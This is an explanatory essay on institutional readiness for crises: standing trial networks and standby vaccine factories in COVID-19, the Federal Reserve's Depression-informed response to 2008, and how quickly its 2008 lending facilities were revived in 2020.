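| Priority for scarce supplies | The Defense Production Act of 1950 | Priority ratings for all six vaccines |
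| Government contracting | BARDA and its existing contracts | Purchase terms for each company, with help from military contracting staff |
| Trials | NIH's HIV research networks | A joint network for COVID-19 |

The improvised parts had limits. FDAnews' *GAO* reports that one vaccine factory waited four to 12 weeks for materials that had previously shipped within a week. Vial filling also slowed Moderna, which asked regulators to let it put more doses in each vial.

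### Trial networks that were already busy

In July 2020 NIH combined several of its clinical trial networks into a COVID-19 Prevention Network. One was the HIV Vaccine Trials Network, which had spent two decades testing vaccines that did not work well enough to approve. It already had clinics, laboratories, trained staff and links with the communities where it recruited volunteers. Moderna's main trial used the combined network and enrolled 30,000 people in about three months. About 37% came from communities of colour, after a deliberate effort to recruit them.

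Pfizer started its main trial on the same day and enrolled over 40,000 people, largely with its own trial organisation and commercial sites. So the NIH network was not the only way to run a large trial quickly. But both companies relied on existing organisations staffed by people who ran trials for a living.

Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19, is a clearer example of standing capacity. Researchers at Oxford drafted the protocol on 10 March 2020, and the first patient joined nine days later. The trial compared several existing drugs with usual care and kept paperwork short enough for busy wards. Its design allowed researchers to add or drop drugs without starting again. The publicly funded National Institute for Health Research was already supporting research nurses and other staff in National Health Service hospitals.

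By mid-June RECOVERY had enrolled more than 11,000 patients at about 175 hospital organisations. On 16 June, 98 days after the first draft of the trial's protocol, its investigators announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. They had given it to 2,104 patients and compared them with 4,321 who received usual care. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 41.4% of those receiving usual care. Among those receiving oxygen without a ventilator, the figures were 23.3% and 26.2%. Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit.

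Research staff were only one reason for this speed. Britain had a single national health service with linked records, its chief medical officers urged hospitals to take part, and hospitals had thousands of patients within weeks. Dexamethasone was also decades old and already in hospital pharmacies, so nobody had to design or manufacture a new drug. Still, other countries had the same drug and plenty of patients, but RECOVERY was the trial that settled whether the drug worked.

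### The factories that were supposed to be ready

After the 2009 influenza pandemic, when vaccine arrived too late for much of the population, the US health department decided to keep factories on standby. In 2012 BARDA chose three sites, run by Emergent BioSolutions in Baltimore, Texas A&M University, and a Novartis business in North Carolina that later became CSL Seqirus. It gave them about $400 million to build or refit plants and train workers. According to GAO, each site was meant to be able to produce 50 million doses of influenza vaccine within four months of receiving a new strain.

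A government team found in 2018 that two of the three sites were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7%, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). BARDA gave the programme about $4 million of work a year on average before the pandemic, while officials estimated that keeping a single plant ready cost $30–60 million a year. BARDA avoided certifying sites as ready for some services because it would then have owed them fees it couldn't afford.

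Other companies were supposed to keep the factories busy, but they feared that the government would push them out in an emergency, and they worried about delays at plants with no record of making approved products. Without their business, the plants sat idle and could not gain that experience.

In 2020 BARDA spent over $750 million to reserve space at the two sites still in the programme. Citeline's *How BARDA Locked Up COVID-19 Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity For Operation Warp Speed* reports that BARDA skipped competitive bidding because it feared private customers would take the space first. BARDA arranged the reservations quickly, but the factories were not ready and still had to hire staff and set up quality systems. BARDA officials told GAO that they were learning in real time. Neither site reliably produced vaccine at the scale the programme had promised.

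Emergent's failure was by far the more damaging. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a congressional staff report for the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, shows that in April 2020 BARDA found failures in the Baltimore plant's quality systems, and FDA inspectors found untrained employees and poor protection against contamination. The government still gave Emergent a $628 million contract in May. In June the FDA told the company that it was not ready for commercial production, and an Emergent executive wrote privately that "room to improve is a huge understatement".

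Emergent began making AstraZeneca's vaccine in July and later made Johnson & Johnson's at the same plant. Microbes spoiled seven AstraZeneca batches in the autumn. Before an FDA visit in February 2021, employees removed tags marking batches with possible quality problems. In March the company told the government that a mix-up between the two vaccines had contaminated millions of doses, and production stopped from April to July.

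The committees counted nearly 400 million doses lost by May 2022. That included about 240 million destroyed for poor quality around the start of 2021, 60 million that expired in quarantine, and 90 million made after the restart. In August the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) added 135 million, bringing the total to 525 million. Most of this was bulk vaccine, measured in doses, because other companies filled the vials. But the FDA released more than 180 million doses' worth that the plant had made before the shutdown. Emergent received $330 million before the government ended the contract.

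The United States could absorb the loss because it had ordered several vaccines. Pfizer and Moderna had promised enough for 200 million people by the end of May 2021. But doses that Emergent spoiled could have gone to other countries, many of which had very little vaccine at the time.

### The masks nobody replaced

The Strategic National Stockpile, a federal reserve of medicines and medical supplies, had too few N95 respirators, masks that filter out fine particles, in early 2020. It held roughly 12 million usable ones, and health officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. The stockpile had released about 85 million during the 2009 pandemic. The government never replaced most of them because stockpile managers spent their limited money on drugs and vaccines against threats such as anthrax and smallpox.

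At that rate, 12 million masks would last little more than a day, and the missing 85 million would have added about nine days. Replacing them would have helped the hospitals that ran short first, but to supply the country for longer, the government also needed manufacturers who could expand production quickly. A mask stockpile needs someone to replace what is used or expires, though it doesn't need skilled staff who stay in practice.

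### Does regular use keep capacity working?

The record mostly supports the idea that capacity in regular use is readier for a crisis than capacity kept on standby. RECOVERY's research nurses, the HIV trial clinics, Pfizer's factories and Moderna's plant were all in use when the pandemic began, while the standby factories were nearly empty. GAO gives a plausible explanation, which is that regular production lets a factory keep experienced workers and test its equipment and quality controls. It also makes the factory easier to inspect. BARDA found it hard to assess a site that was making nothing.

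But it also matters how closely the earlier work resembled the emergency work. Before 2020 the standby sites had made small batches for trials, and BARDA officials said this experience did not necessarily carry over to commercial production. Moderna's 100 batches were also for trials, which helps explain why it needed Lonza to make vaccine for the whole country. The HIV clinics could adapt more easily because a COVID-19 vaccine trial uses much the same skills as an HIV vaccine trial.

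Idleness also can't explain everything that went wrong in Baltimore. Texas A&M's site had been idle too, and auditors found poor record-keeping at its main subcontractor, but no losses on the scale of Emergent's. Emergent's managers knew about serious problems and played them down, and the government kept using the plant after its own inspectors had objected. Emergent BioSolutions' *Emergent and HHS Agree to End CIADM Arrangement* called the standby programme a "logical and innovative idea" and contrasted it with how the government had carried it out. Idleness and poor management probably both contributed. More regular work would have exposed the plant's problems years earlier, when they could have been fixed without losing vaccine during a pandemic.

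Some of the causation may also run the other way, since well-run factories attract customers. A few cases from one pandemic aren't enough to separate that effect from the benefit of practice.

BARDA has replaced the standby programme with a consortium of manufacturers called BioMaP, on the theory that large companies can maintain their skills through ordinary commercial work. In 2022 it aimed to produce enough vaccine for the whole US population within 130 days of identifying a threat. Officials at one of the old sites warned GAO that without regular orders the consortium would exist mainly on paper.

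## How did research on the Great Depression shape the Federal Reserve's response in 2008?

A central bank needs the legal power to lend in order to respond to a financial crisis. When the financial system nearly collapsed in 2008, the chair of the Federal Reserve was Ben Bernanke, an economist who had spent much of his career studying the Great Depression. The Fed lent on a huge scale, and most large financial firms survived. It is hard to say how much of that response came from research on the Depression, because some of it rested on old laws and ordinary central banking practice.

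### What went wrong in the 1930s

Close to 40% of the 25,000 banks in the United States in 1929 had failed or merged by 1933. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Banking, Credit, and Economic Fluctuations*, Bernanke (2022) recalls that in the late 1970s the leading explanation of the Depression was one Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz had published in 1963. They blamed a collapse of the money supply (cash plus bank deposits). Each dollar a bank holds in reserve supports several dollars of deposits, so when frightened people drained reserves by withdrawing cash, deposits shrank by more than the amount withdrawn. The Fed could have replaced the reserves by buying bonds or lending to banks, but it mostly didn't.

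The money supply, prices and output fell together during the Depression, so the figures alone aren't enough to tell which caused which. Friedman and Schwartz therefore looked for times when the money supply changed for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy. *On Milton Friedman's Ninetieth Birthday* (Bernanke 2002) reviews their main cases. In October 1931 the Fed sharply raised interest rates to stop investors from exchanging dollars for gold. That month 522 banks closed, and the slump got worse. In April 1932 Congress pressed the Fed into buying large amounts of bonds, and by August both prices and production were rising. The Fed stopped buying soon after Congress adjourned in July, and the economy relapsed. No single case settles whether money drove the slump, but the evidence is stronger because the economy worsened after the Fed tightened and improved after it eased.

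The Fed had the tools to act in the early 1930s, and Congress had created it in 1913 largely to deal with bank panics. Before then, associations of city banks had contained panics tolerably well by temporarily refusing to pay out cash while strong banks lent to solvent weak ones. Once the Fed existed, the large banks left this job to it, but the Fed didn't do it. Fed officials thought that weeding out weak banks was healthy, and most of the failing banks weren't Fed members.

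Friedman and Schwartz treated bank failures mainly as a loss of money. Bernanke (1983), in *Non-Monetary Effects of the Financial Crisis*, argued that the failures also damaged the supply of credit. Banks spend years learning which borrowers are likely to repay. When a bank fails, much of that knowledge is lost, and the surviving banks, afraid of runs, prefer safe bonds to loans. Falling prices also weakened borrowers, whose incomes and collateral shrank while their debts stayed the same. In each of 22 cities surveyed at the start of 1934, between 21% and 62% of mortgaged owner-occupied homes were in default. These problems raised what Bernanke called the cost of credit intermediation, the cost of getting money from savers to good borrowers, including checking on borrowers and losses from bad ones.

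To test the idea, Bernanke used monthly data from 1919 to 1941 to estimate how unexpected changes in money or prices affected industrial production. These changes explained at most half the fall in output between mid-1930 and March 1933. Adding the deposits of failing banks and the debts of failing businesses improved the explanation. Friedman and Schwartz had anticipated this kind of argument and pointed to Canada, where output fell as far as in the United States even though no significant bank failed. Bernanke replied that Canada depended unusually heavily on the US economy. Across 26 countries, those with severe banking panics had deeper slumps than others with the same exchange-rate policy.

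If only the money supply matters, a central bank can let banks fail as long as it replaces the lost money. If the banks' knowledge of borrowers matters too, the central bank also has to keep lenders in business.

### How a run can break a sound bank

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published a model of bank runs in 1983, which the Minneapolis Fed later reprinted (Diamond and Dybvig 2000, *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*). *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) explains the model with an example. A hundred people each deposit $1 in a bank. The bank invests the $100 in an asset that pays back $1 per dollar if the bank sells early and $2 if it waits. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and about $1.81 to anyone who waits.

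If only those 25 people withdraw, the bank sells $32 of the investment to pay them. The other $68 doubles to $136, exactly enough to pay the 75 who waited. The table shows what happens if more people withdraw early.

| People who withdraw early | Amount the bank has to sell | What each person who waits receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | $32.00 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $51.20 | $1.63 |
| 56 | $71.68 | $1.29 |
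| 57 | $72.96 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $89.60 | $0.69 |
| 79 | All $100, and still short | Nothing |

Waiting is the better choice if there are up to 56 withdrawals. With 57 or more, waiting brings less than $1.28, so anyone who expects that many should rush to the bank too. A run can therefore start because people expect one, even though nothing is wrong with the investment. Diamond points out that a false newspaper story could be enough to start a run, since readers who know it's false may still expect others to believe it.

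Deposit insurance removes the reason to run. A central bank can have much the same effect by lending a bank cash against its investment, so the bank doesn't have to sell it early. Walter Bagehot urged central banks to lend freely in a panic in the 19th century, long before the model. Diamond and Dybvig explained precisely why a sound bank might need such help, but in their example everyone knows what the investment is worth. In a real panic, it's often unclear whether a bank is sound.

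### From the library to the Fed

Bernanke joined the Fed's board in August 2002. That November, at a conference for Friedman's birthday, he told Friedman and Schwartz that they were right about the Fed's role in the Depression and promised that "we won't do it again". Field observes in *The Interwar Housing Cycle in the Light of 2001-2012* that Friedman and Schwartz had mainly faulted the Fed for inaction, so Bernanke was really promising that it would not stand by again.

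Two weeks later he gave a more practical speech, *Deflation* (Bernanke, 2002), about what the Fed could do if prices were falling and it had already cut its interest rate to zero. His options included promising to keep the rate at zero for some time, buying longer-term government bonds or mortgage securities, and offering banks fixed-term loans against a wide range of collateral. He added in a footnote that the Fed could also lend directly to businesses in an emergency, a power it hadn't used since the Depression.

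President George W. Bush later appointed Bernanke to chair the Fed. Bernanke took over in February 2006, about a year before the first signs of the crisis, according to Clark in *Dr. Ben Bernanke recognized for world-changing economic insights with Nobel Memorial Prize*.

### What the Fed applied and what it had to invent

The crisis began with losses on subprime mortgages, which lenders had given to people who wouldn't normally qualify. In August 2007 investors stopped renewing short-term loans to funds that held such mortgages, and this kind of borrowing fell by 20% in a month.

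The table pairs the main measures with the earlier work that seems closest to them. It includes the government's wider response because the Fed and the Treasury worked together. The matching is partly inference, since officials seldom cite papers when they announce a measure.

| Measure | Closest research or precedent | What was new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lending to banks and cutting interest rates, from August 2007 | Bagehot; Friedman and Schwartz | Little |
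| Emergency lending to investment banks and money market funds, 2008 | Diamond and Dybvig | Borrowers that weren't banks |
| Support for markets in business debt and securitised loans, 2008–09 | Bernanke's work on credit | Rescuing markets as well as lenders |
| Rescues of Bear Stearns, an investment bank, and AIG, an insurer, 2008 | Bagehot; Bernanke's work on credit | No model for rescuing such firms |
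| Government capital for banks, from late 2008 | Research by Bernanke and Mark Gertler on bank capital | Deciding how much, and on what terms |
| Large bond purchases, from late 2008 | The Fed's purchases of 1932; the 2002 speech | No good estimate of the effect |
| Guidance on future interest rates, from December 2008 | Japan's policy; the 2002 speech | Finding wording that markets would believe |
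| Stress tests, spring 2009 | The bank holiday of 1933 | Testing banks against an imagined recession |

The San Francisco Fed's *Ben Bernanke* (2025), a talk by the bank's president, Mary Daly, describes the Fed's 2007 measures as ordinary business and most of the later ones as largely untested. The Fed had to stretch existing principles to lend to AIG, an insurance company, since Diamond and Dybvig's model concerned bank depositors. Prat Sabartés (2022), in *Ben Bernanke, un economista entre dos grandes depresiones*, recounts Bernanke's defence that the $85 billion loan was still classic last-resort lending because AIG had put up good assets as collateral. The Fed had recovered its money by 2012.

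The 2009 stress tests had a closer precedent in 1933, when President Franklin Roosevelt shut every bank and promised to reopen only the healthy ones. In the stress tests, regulators estimated whether large banks could survive a deep recession, and those that couldn't had to raise money from investors or take it from the government. Bernanke thinks both measures worked by convincing the public that the banks still operating were safe. He says the banking system didn't fully stabilise until the stress tests, more than a year and a half after the first runs.

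Bernanke's 2002 speech was only a partial guide to the Fed's response. In it, he preferred to lower longer-term interest rates by announcing a ceiling on them and buying as many bonds as necessary to enforce it. The Fed instead made large purchases without a ceiling. Bernanke also warned that it would be hard to judge how strongly unusual measures would affect the economy, and this uncertainty proved serious.

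The response also depended heavily on law. The Fed could lend to investment banks and other companies only because of a power dating from the Depression. Deposit insurance, also created in the 1930s, meant that few ordinary savers ran on their banks in 2008. And because the dollar was no longer tied to gold, the Fed didn't have to raise interest rates to defend it. Given these differences, research alone can't be credited for the milder outcome. It probably helped most by speeding up decisions, since officials in 2008 didn't have to argue for two years about whether letting banks fail was healthy.

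### Why knowledge of the Depression didn't prevent the crisis

In his 2002 speech on deflation, Bernanke called the American banking system "healthy and well-regulated". The Fed's tools suited a financial system dominated by banks, but by the time of the crisis, more than half of private credit in the United States flowed through firms outside commercial banking. These "shadow banks", such as investment banks and money market funds, relied on short-term money much as banks do, but they had no deposit insurance and couldn't normally borrow from the Fed.

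The subprime losses also looked too small to cause a disaster. In the spoken version of his Nobel lecture, *Ben Bernanke's Nobel Prize Lecture* (2022), Bernanke recalls that a Fed employee calculated the loss if every subprime mortgage in the world became worthless in a day, and it was similar to the loss from a bad day on the stock market. But the mortgages were scattered through the financial system, and investors couldn't tell which firms held them, so they pulled their money out of many firms at once. This is fairly close to the logic of Diamond and Dybvig, in which expectations can cause far more damage than the original loss. The Fed employee's calculation covered only the direct losses, although the theory was already 24 years old.

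Bernanke (2018), in *The Real Effects of Disrupted Credit*, calls the failure to foresee the crisis a failure of economic engineering. He argues that when a bridge collapses, people should improve how bridges are designed and inspected rather than rethink physics. This is a reasonable defence of economic theory but a weaker defence of the Fed, which helped supervise the financial system. The Baseline Scenario's blog post *Waiting For The Federal Reserve’s Next Apology* (2009) argued that Bernanke, who had apologised for the Fed's role in the 1930s, owed the public a second apology, or at least a statement of responsibility.

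He criticizes economics more harshly for underestimating the damage once the crisis had begun. His research had inclined him to expect serious harm, but it gave policymakers few numbers they could use. The standard models included interest rates and share prices but had no good way to represent a breakdown of lending. The Fed's forecasts therefore greatly underpredicted the rise in unemployment in 2009, even in scenarios designed for extreme financial stress. Unemployment reached 10% that October. Almost all other forecasters made similar mistakes.

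The size of a response depends on the expected size of the harm. On 16 September 2008, a day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Fed's rate-setting committee left its main interest rate at 2%. Some economists blame the whole recession on overly tight policy that autumn. Bernanke replies that they rely on revised data the Fed didn't have at the time, and that such small policy changes couldn't have had such a large effect. His reply is fairly convincing about the cause of the recession, but it doesn't show that holding the rate at 2% was right. Better forecasts would probably have led the committee to cut sooner.

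In a 2018 paper, Bernanke compared how well different signs of financial trouble predicted the economy's decline. Measures of panic among lenders did much better than measures of housing and mortgage quality, which supports the Fed's decision to concentrate on stopping the panic. The timing of job losses also supports it, since the economy lost fewer than 1.2 million jobs in the eight months before Lehman failed and nearly 5.4 million in the eight months from September 2008. But Atif Mian and Amir Sufi, two economists who study household debt, put more weight on indebted homeowners and think the government should have done more for borrowers. Bernanke is also judging a policy he led, though other researchers can check his statistics.

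### Could the Fed have saved Lehman?

Lehman's collapse fits least well with the idea that the Fed had learned from the Depression. Fed officials later said they couldn't legally save the firm because it lacked adequate security for an emergency loan. In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018), the Johns Hopkins economist Laurence Ball argues that Lehman had enough collateral to borrow what it needed. He found no evidence that officials had checked the collateral before deciding not to lend. He attributes the decision mainly to the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, who he says was influenced by opposition to another bailout.

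Defenders of the Fed answer that Lehman's assets were worth much less than it claimed, so a loan would only have let creditors withdraw their money before the firm failed anyway. The assets' value is hard to determine because it depended partly on the panic. But if officials made no serious estimate at the time, as Ball argues, a later estimate can't explain their decision not to lend.

Research on the Depression wasn't sufficient to prevent Lehman's failure, whether Ball or the Fed is right about the cause. On both accounts, the Fed understood the danger. Ball argues that officials also had the power to act and let Lehman fail anyway, while the Fed maintains that it lacked the legal means.

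### When the comparison misled people

Barry Eichengreen, an economic historian at the University of California, Berkeley, has studied how the comparison with the 1930s affected policy, most directly in Eichengreen (2012), *Economic History and Economic Policy*. According to a passage quoted by Conversable Economist (2011), the comparison made stimulus spending seem legitimate and new trade barriers seem illegitimate. The case against trade barriers relied on the common belief that the Smoot-Hawley Tariff of 1930 had worsened the Depression, but Eichengreen says modern research finds that the tariff played at most a minor part. This doubtful belief may have helped policymakers avoid a bad policy, but another could just as easily have led them to adopt one.

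Eichengreen also thinks success made leaders complacent. At an event at Brookings, a Washington research institute, he praised policymakers for avoiding another Depression but argued they could have applied its lessons better before and after the crisis. He told an interviewer, in an article carried by History News Network, that averting a depression had let policymakers declare it was time to return to normal policies, a step he considers premature.

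His complaint about the aftermath seems to apply more to governments than to the Fed. The Fed bought bonds in three rounds, and in 2012 it specified the economic conditions that would have to hold before it considered raising interest rates. In his Nobel lecture, Bernanke lists inadequate government spending, followed by austerity by 2013, among the reasons for the slow recovery.

### Did it depend on one person?

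Prat Sabartés calls it great luck that Bernanke, an expert on the Depression, was running the Fed in 2008. Friedman and Schwartz made a similar argument about the 1930s. They thought Benjamin Strong, who led the Federal Reserve System through the 1920s, would have avoided many of its later mistakes had he not died in 1928. Bernanke was more cautious. He said in 2002 that nobody can know what Strong would have done, but that the Fed after 1928 lacked leadership and expertise, and that either a better leader or a more centralised structure might have helped.

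There is good evidence that the Fed as an institution held much of the relevant knowledge by 2008. Before Bernanke joined, it had lent money to calm markets after the stock market crash of 1987 and the terrorist attacks of September 2001. His speech on deflation cites a 2000 Fed staff paper on what to do when interest rates reach zero and a 2002 Fed study of Japan's experience. The San Francisco Fed's *What is deflation, what are the risks of deflation* also describes policymakers exploring ways to prevent and fight deflation around that time. Christina Romer, another scholar of the Depression, became President Barack Obama's chief economic adviser in 2009.

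Bernanke probably mattered more for the decision to use untested measures on a large scale. Daly says that his years of research helped him recognise the danger, and that he acted despite intense criticism. Her talk was a tribute from a serving Fed official, so it isn't neutral evidence, but the claim is plausible. A chair who knew of the same tools only from staff papers might well have waited longer to use them. But Bernanke couldn't act alone. The Fed's board had to agree that an emergency was serious enough to justify lending directly to companies. He had also made committee meetings less dependent on the chair by having members give their views before he gave his, a change for which Daly cites the transcript of the March 2006 meeting.

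In 2020 the Fed reopened several of its 2008 programmes under Jerome Powell, a lawyer by training. It could set them up without a scholar of the Depression as chair, partly because it had learned from using them in 2008.

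## Were the 2008 lending programmes faster to use again in 2020?

In March 2020, when the pandemic set off a rush for cash, the Fed revived several lending programmes it had invented in 2008, which allows a rare comparison between the first and second use of the same measures. The second time, the Fed acted earlier in the crisis and on several markets at once, but the three programmes with the clearest dates all took longer to open after their announcement than they had in 2008.

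### How a lending facility works

A lending facility is a central bank's offer to lend on published terms to anyone who qualifies. The terms set out who can borrow, the collateral they must post, the interest rate and the length of the loan. Banks have long had a permanent facility, the discount window. In 2008 the Fed made similar offers to other parts of the financial system.

The Primary Dealer Credit Facility lends cash to the large securities firms that trade government bonds with the New York Fed. Most of them aren't banks, so they can't use the discount window. The Congressional Research Service (2008) called the facility a major departure from past policy.

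The facility for money market funds was less direct. These funds hold short-term, low-risk investments, and many investors treat them almost like bank accounts. If too many investors withdraw at once, a fund has to sell assets in a market with few buyers. Lending to the fund itself would magnify any losses for the investors who stayed, giving them another reason to leave. The Fed therefore lent to banks, which used the money to buy the funds' assets, and the Fed took the loss if an asset went bad.

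Commercial paper is a short-term IOU that companies sell to cover costs such as payroll. To support this market, the Fed set up a separate company and lent it money to buy three-month paper from issuers.

### Measuring the two delays

Calculating decision time requires a date for the start of the stress. Anadu, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) date the runs on money market funds from 15 September 2008, when Lehman failed, and from 6 March 2020. The table uses the same dates for commercial paper, since the funds were major buyers of it and its price came under pressure at about the same time. The start dates for primary dealers are rougher. The other dates come mostly from the Fed's announcements.

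| Facility | Stress begins | Announcement | First operation | Decision time (days) | Set-up time (days) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money market funds, 2008 | 15 September | 19 September | 22 September | 4 | 3 |
| Money market funds, 2020 | 6 March | 18 March | 23 March | 12 | 5 |
| Commercial paper, 2008 | 15 September | 7 October | 27 October | 22 | 20 |
| Commercial paper, 2020 | 6 March | 17 March | 14 April | 11 | 28 |
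| Primary dealers, 2008 | Week of 10 March | 16 March | 17 March | Under 7 | 1 |
| Primary dealers, 2020 | Early March | 17 March | 20 March | Up to about 14 | 3 |

Set-up took longer in 2020 than in 2008 in all three cases, though by only two days for dealers and money funds. Decision time fell clearly only for commercial paper, where it halved. Even there, the total delay fell only from 42 days to 39.

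The Fed's improvement in 2020 looks much larger if the 2008 response is timed from August 2007, when the financial crisis began. Measured that way, the dealer facility took seven months and the commercial paper facility took 14. Brookings' *Charting the Financial Crisis* (2018) also describes the government as slow to act at first. The Fed announced the three facilities over almost seven months in 2008, each after a major firm or market was already in serious trouble. In 2020 it announced all three within two days.

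The Federal Reserve's own announcements reflect its faster response in 2020. Its *Board announces creation of the Commercial Paper Funding Facility (CPFF)* (2008) described a market under strain "in recent weeks", while its announcement of the new version (Federal Reserve, 2020) described strain "in recent days". The law firm WilmerHale's *Federal Reserve Announces Commercial Paper Funding Facility* (2020) also noted that the facility came earlier in the turmoil this time.

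I think this earlier, broader action is the best evidence that having the 2008 programmes to draw on saved time. But measuring the first response from 2007 makes the 2020 response look better by comparison, because the earlier crisis worsened slowly for a year, giving policymakers time to hesitate, while the pandemic hit American markets within weeks.

### Why set-up was no quicker

Boyarchenko, Crump and colleagues (2022), all at the New York Fed, write that reviving the commercial paper facility was much easier than building one from scratch. The Fed reused its earlier blueprints for legal terms, trading, custody and risk management. That surely saved work, but the time from announcement to first purchase was no shorter than in 2008.

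One reason is that the Fed still had the design from 2008 but had dissolved the original company in 2010. It had to create another and again hire outside firms to manage the investments and hold the securities. Companies also had to register before they could sell paper to the facility, and registration opened only on 6 April, 20 days after the announcement (New York Fed, 2020).

The Fed also announced the facility before it had settled the details. Six days later it lowered the price and made paper from state and local governments eligible. Announcing early shortens decision time and lengthens set-up time, but does not necessarily delay the first purchase.

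How fast a facility opens seems to depend more on its type than on whether the Fed has used it before. The dealer facility opened in a day in March 2008 because it served firms the New York Fed already traded with, at the discount window's interest rate. Another new programme that month lent government bonds to the same firms, but through auctions. The Federal Reserve (2008) announced it on 11 March and scheduled the first auction for 16 days later.

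### What an announcement can do by itself

A slow set-up did less harm than it would have with a vaccine, because a believable promise to lend can calm a market before anyone borrows. Boyarchenko and colleagues track the spread on commercial paper, the extra interest issuers pay above a benchmark rate. The spread on one-week paper from highly rated companies outside finance fell from 1.17 percentage points on 17 March to 0.11 on 14 April, the day the facility made its first purchase. This fits the theory of bank runs, in which people withdraw largely because they expect others to.

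But the promise worked less well for three-month paper. The spread for the same kind of company kept rising until 1 April, when it reached 3.22 points, and was still 1.25 points when purchases began. The Fed was also cutting interest rates, buying bonds and opening other facilities, so the fall in spreads can't all be attributed to the commercial paper announcement.

Anadu and colleagues tried more carefully to isolate the effect of one facility, the one for money funds. They reasoned that it should most help funds that held many hard-to-sell assets. After the facility opened, funds for institutional investors whose share of such assets was 10 percentage points higher had daily flows about 0.4 points better, or 8 points over 20 business days. They found no such relationship for funds serving individuals. This is decent evidence that the facility worked, but it doesn't show that having a template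 made it work better.

The experience of 2008 didn't prevent the run in 2020 either. Funds based in the United States lost 19% of their assets, compared with 18% in 2008. One reform meant to make runs less likely may have contributed. Rules that took effect in October 2016 allowed funds to charge fees or suspend withdrawals when their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. Institutional investors withdrew more from funds that were closer to that threshold, apparently because they feared being locked in.

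### Changing the playbook

The Fed could not simply reopen the 2008 facilities on the same terms. In 2008 the money fund facility accepted only commercial paper backed by assets such as customers' unpaid bills. That kind of paper made up just 44% of what banks pledged in 2020. Certificates of deposit, which are tradable bank deposits, made up another 36%. The facility's busiest day was 25 March, two days after it opened, when it began accepting them.

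The dealer facility also changed. *The Primary Dealer Credit Facility* (Martin and McLaughlin, 2022) reports that the 2008 version made only overnight loans, while the 2020 version lent for up to 90 days. In 2020, loans of a week or longer made up 96% of the money lent, so an exact copy of the old facility would have missed most of the demand. The 2008 template was useful partly because experienced staff could alter it.

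### Programmes without a template

The Fed also created programmes in 2020 that had no counterpart in 2008. The table's dates and lending figures come from *The Fed's Emergency Facilities* (Singh, 2020), a presentation by the head of the New York Fed's markets group.

| Facility | Used in 2008–09? | Set-up time in 2020 (days) | Peak use by early July 2020 ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary dealers | Yes | 3 | 33 |
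| Money market funds | Yes | 5 | 53 |
| Banks making Paycheck Protection loans | No | 7 | 68 |
| Commercial paper | Yes | 28 | 4 |
| State and local governments | No | 47 | 1 |
| Existing corporate bonds | No | 50 | 10 |
| Securitised consumer and business loans | Yes | 86 | 0 |
| New corporate bonds and loans | No | 98 | 0 |

The facilities modelled on 2008 programmes generally opened sooner than the new ones, but there were exceptions. The Paycheck Protection facility was new and opened in a week. It lent to banks, which the Fed already dealt with, against small-business loans that the government guaranteed. The facility for securitised loans took nearly three months, even though it had a predecessor. It is still the only revived programme that clearly opened faster than its original, which took about four months from its announcement in November 2008.

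The Main Street programme for medium-sized businesses was among the slowest. The Federal Reserve (2020) promised it on 23 March and published terms on 9 April, but didn't start buying loans until July. These businesses don't sell standard securities that the Fed can buy in a market, so it had to write loan terms that suited very different companies and get banks to make the loans and keep a share of the risk. It bought about $17 billion of loans, out of a planned maximum of $600 billion. The facility for state and local governments could lend up to $500 billion but had only two borrowers, the state of Illinois and New York's transit authority.

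Low take-up is hard to interpret. Boyarchenko and colleagues argue that a backstop can succeed without much use, citing the commercial paper facility, which peaked at $4.3 billion in 2020, compared with nearly $350 billion in 2008. Their argument is reasonable for a market where private buyers return once they know the Fed is ready to buy, and it may also apply to local government bonds. It's a weaker defence of the Main Street programme, because a medium-sized company that needs a loan gains little from a programme it can't use.

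### Other reasons the two crises differed

The 2008 crisis came from inside the financial system. A virus caused the 2020 crisis, and nobody could blame the borrowers for it, which probably made it easier to agree on a rescue. Banks also had more capital in 2020 and could lend to companies that had trouble selling commercial paper. The commercial paper market had shrunk from a peak of $2.1 trillion in 2007 to about $1.1 trillion. Both changes would have reduced the demand for emergency loans even if the Fed had learned nothing from 2008.

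Congress also helped by providing up to $500 billion to the Treasury to support Fed programmes, a decision that *The Federal Reserve's Response to COVID-19* (Labonte, 2021) describes as unprecedented. But this only became law on 27 March, so it can't explain why the Fed had announced its first three facilities by 18 March. It matters more for the later programmes and the speed of the recovery.

Since 2010 the law has also required the Fed to get the Treasury secretary's approval for this kind of emergency lending. The Treasury gave it quickly in 2020, along with $10 billion to absorb losses at the commercial paper facility and another $10 billion for the money fund facility. With a less cooperative Treasury, restarting the programmes might have taken much longer.

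### Keeping the knowledge for next time

Several people have tried to preserve what officials learned in 2008. *First responders* (Bernanke, Geithner and colleagues, 2020) covers the American response in nearly 600 pages, including chapters on the Fed's older lending tools and its new ones. Its lead editors include Timothy Geithner, who led the New York Fed in 2008, and Paulson, who was Treasury secretary at the time.

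Yale's Program on Financial Stability has a broader catalogue of crisis interventions, the New Bagehot Project, which has been its main work since 2017. The economist Andrew Metrick leads the programme, which began in 2013 to preserve knowledge about crises and the tools for fighting them, according to NJIT's *Yale Program On Financial Stability Analyzes Sources And Consequences Great Recession*. The project's *Market Support Programs* lists the 2008 commercial paper facility's purpose, dates, legal authority, interest rate and peak use, so an official designing something similar can start from those terms.

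*Banking-Crisis Interventions Across Time and Space* (Metrick and Schmelzing, 2021) presents a related database of 1,946 interventions in 143 countries, going back to the Roman Empire. Yale also interviews former officials, including Singh in 2022, and these interviews can capture reasoning that isn't in the public documents.

It's unclear how much officials use this material. In 2020 Yale offered policymakers its case summaries and a tracker of new measures, in a statement reposted by beSpacific, but the offer doesn't show that anyone used them. The Fed had its own files and some of the same staff from 2008, so the catalogue is probably more useful to a country whose central bank has never run such a programme.

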